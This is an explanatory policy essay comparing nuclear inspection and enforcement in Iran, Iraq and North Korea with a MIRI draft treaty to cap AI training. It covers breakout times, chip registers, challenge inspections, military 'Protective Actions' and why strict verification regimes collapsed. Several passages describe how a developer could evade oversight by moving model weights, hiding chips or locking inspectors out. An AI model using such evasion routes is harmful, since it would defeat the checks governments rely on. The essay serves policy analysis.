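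The Board met again the following week. Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran had argued in a statement to member states the day before that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee it wouldn't use the information to plan further attacks. Iran had said in September that it had not decided whether to leave the NPT, but by November its members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

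### What force did to monitoring

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, which probably slowed any attempt to make a bomb. They also ended the inspections that had measured nearly all of the most dangerous uranium a few days earlier. Governments now know less about that uranium than they did before the bombing.

Something similar happened in Iraq in 1998. Inspectors left just before American and British aircraft attacked, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, inspectors gained much wider access because a defeated Iraq had to accept it as a condition of the ceasefire. Force seems to help monitors only when the attacked state agrees to terms afterwards, and the strikes on Iran produced no such settlement.

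Model weights are easier to move and copy than uranium, so an air strike on a data centre could also fail because the operator of a forbidden training run had already sent them elsewhere. After a strike, the state would probably expel inspectors from its other data centres, and could then use all the chips there without monitoring.

Iran's fear about how inspection data would be used also applies to the MIRI draft. The draft's technical body would hold a register of every large chip cluster in the member states and would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A government that expected conflict with either country might see the register as a list of targets. Baker cites the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other where their nuclear bases were, but this is only partly reassuring, because each could strike back.

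### How long would a breakout take?

Governments had time to respond slowly to North Korea and Iran because the two countries' nuclear programmes also moved slowly. Nuclear breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, excluding the work of building it. American officials estimated Iran's at two or three months before the 2015 deal, which they designed to lengthen it to at least a year.

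Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium shortened the time it would need to make a bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium. By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A plant that would need a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium could do it in about four days from Iran's stock, plus the time to rearrange its centrifuges. Making the bomb parts would take another one to three weeks.

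A group of 100,000 H100s has about 2 percent of the computing power Google holds. At half speed, it would perform about 5 × 10^19 FLOP a second and reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

| Forbidden thing | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium | Natural uranium, in a plant of the size just described | 1 year |
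| The same | 60 percent uranium, in the same plant | About 4 days |
| A training run of 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | Under 6 hours |
| A training run of 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 2.3 days |
| A training run of 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | About 23 days |
| A large new training run | No chips and no chip factories | A decade or more |

The first AI row is less alarming than it looks, since models trained with 10^24 FLOP are already public. The 10^26 row is more relevant, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that. Even so, 23 days is a minimum, because the developer would need the code and data ready, would have to do post-training afterwards, and could have failed runs, which are common. But a cheating developer could do much of the preparation in experiments too small for the draft to require any oversight. The drafters most want to know how long it would take to build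 a superintelligence, which nobody can calculate.

The draft's own procedures would use up about a quarter of the 23-day run, not counting the Executive Council's deliberations. A state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, and another 24 hours to open the site once the Council has ordered a challenge inspection. Inspectors already inside a declared data centre would know of a violation much sooner, perhaps within minutes. If the host then locked them out, other governments would have about three weeks to stop the run. After the June 2025 finding on Iran, the Board took fifteen months just to send the case to the Security Council.

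A late response also does more harm with AI. The Council punished North Korea only after its first test, and North Korea kept its bombs, but the number it could build still depended on how much plutonium and uranium it could produce. A finished model can be copied without any such limit. The threat of later punishment may not deter the developer either, because someone who expects a superintelligence to bring overwhelming power has little reason to fear sanctions that arrive after it is finished.

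Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that breakout would be too quick if the chips still existed. They reply that good verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the ban, would be enough to stop a rogue state, and that if the chips were destroyed, the world would lose the useful work they do. The first argument depends on political will that has been missing in the nuclear cases. The second is stronger, because it would be much harder to get governments to sign a ban that shut down existing AI services.

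If governments removed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator would have to rebuild a chip industry, which would take perhaps a decade and be conspicuous throughout. Better algorithms would shorten that time by letting the violator make do with fewer or worse chips.

Scher and colleagues mention some options between these two. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters that let either side shut them down permanently, or build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also put the main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left the agreement. The switches and locks would need tamper-proof hardware that doesn't exist yet, and each government would have to give a rival power over services that its economy depends on.

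### The draft's enforcement steps

The draft sets out a sequence of responses, each more drastic than the last.

| Step | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Any party | The accused state acknowledges it within 36 hours and answers within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, unanimously | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 inspections a year in one party's territory |
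| Penalties | Executive Council | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, or a call for sanctions |
| "Protective Actions" | Any party with credible evidence | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, as a last resort except in emergencies |
| Withdrawal | The departing state | 12 months' notice; it gives up its large clusters and chip-making equipment first |

A state that took Protective Actions would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Parties could take the same measures against states that had never joined or had left.

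Scher and colleagues argue that states will act against grave threats whatever a treaty allows, so spelling out the conditions for action strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. Their precedents include the sanctions on Iran and North Korea, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes. They are poor evidence that force works, since Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet and inspectors lost access after both bombing campaigns.

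The hardest case is a violation by the United States or China, the two leading members. The Council acts by unanimous consent, so either could presumably block a finding against itself, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The other's only remaining option under the treaty would be Protective Actions, which would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. A promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance. The two could act together against smaller states if they agreed.

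A suspect's allies can hinder enforcement well short of war. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that states have historically not used their right to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power behind it. They recommend that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would partly fix the problem with the draft, which requires both Washington and Beijing to approve each challenge. It would also make inspections depend more on the alarms, which so far produce too many false ones to send inspectors out every time.

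Governments can also be wrong about what they are attacking, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. On the first day of the 2026 war, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, cites an investigation that found the likely cause was old data that still listed the school as a military compound. A few hundred chips could be hidden in any ordinary building, and information about their location could go out of date within a day.

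The withdrawal rule is stricter than the NPT's, which requires only three months' notice and doesn't make the departing state hand anything over. A government leaving in good faith might comply, but one leaving to build a superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips, as North Korea kept its plutonium. The other parties would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

### When states have agreed to strict verification

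Sanctions, strikes and inspections all depend on governments wanting the ban to hold. To learn what made governments want this in the past, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They found that nearly 40 percent provided for no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

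*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how strict their verification was, based on features such as how far inspectors could go and whether a state could refuse them.

| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 59 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 54 | United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
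| 2015 Iran deal | 49 | United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36 | United States and Russia both left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 14 | In force |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill millions, yet the treaty banning them has almost no verification. Miars and colleagues think political symmetry explains more than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had something to hide and something to fear, and each was strong enough to insist on inspecting the other. Both Uppsala studies came out of a two-day research event, and the scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so the pattern matters more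 than the exact numbers.

The four agreements with the highest scores have all expired or collapsed. START I reached the end of its term, but the INF Treaty's end is a warning for an AI ban because the United States believed it had detected a violation, failed to get Russia to correct it, and withdrew.

Tefera and colleagues conclude that strict verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". They also write that the most durable systems arose between adversaries who had everything to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to detect it. The second description fits the Cold War treaties better, since states that trusted each other would have had less need for inspectors living beside a missile factory. An AI ban might meet the same condition if the American and Chinese governments came to believe that a superintelligence built by either would endanger both.

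Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and in late 2026 the two still have no agreement limiting the training of AI models. They are also less evenly matched than the two Cold War powers were. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so a freeze would require it to give up a lead and China to stop trying to close it. Iran is the closest current test of joint enforcement, and there the United States sponsored the September referral while China voted against it.

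Tefera and colleagues suggest that willing countries could go ahead without the great powers, as 111 states did when they signed the convention banning cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the convention still damaged the reputation of countries that used the weapons. This approach could work for the rules on autonomous weapons that they propose. It would do little for a cap on training, because most of the chips are in the United States and China, which would not be taking part.

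A pause by one country alone wouldn't last either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI therefore proposes that the two governments start with smaller steps. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. Next they would open a secure channel between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. Then they would negotiate verifiable limits on training while testing verification methods together, and finally turn those limits into an international agreement. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the full draft right away, but argues that a crisis or a near miss could change their minds quickly. Methods for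 checking chip use would have to be ready by then, and most are still prototypes.
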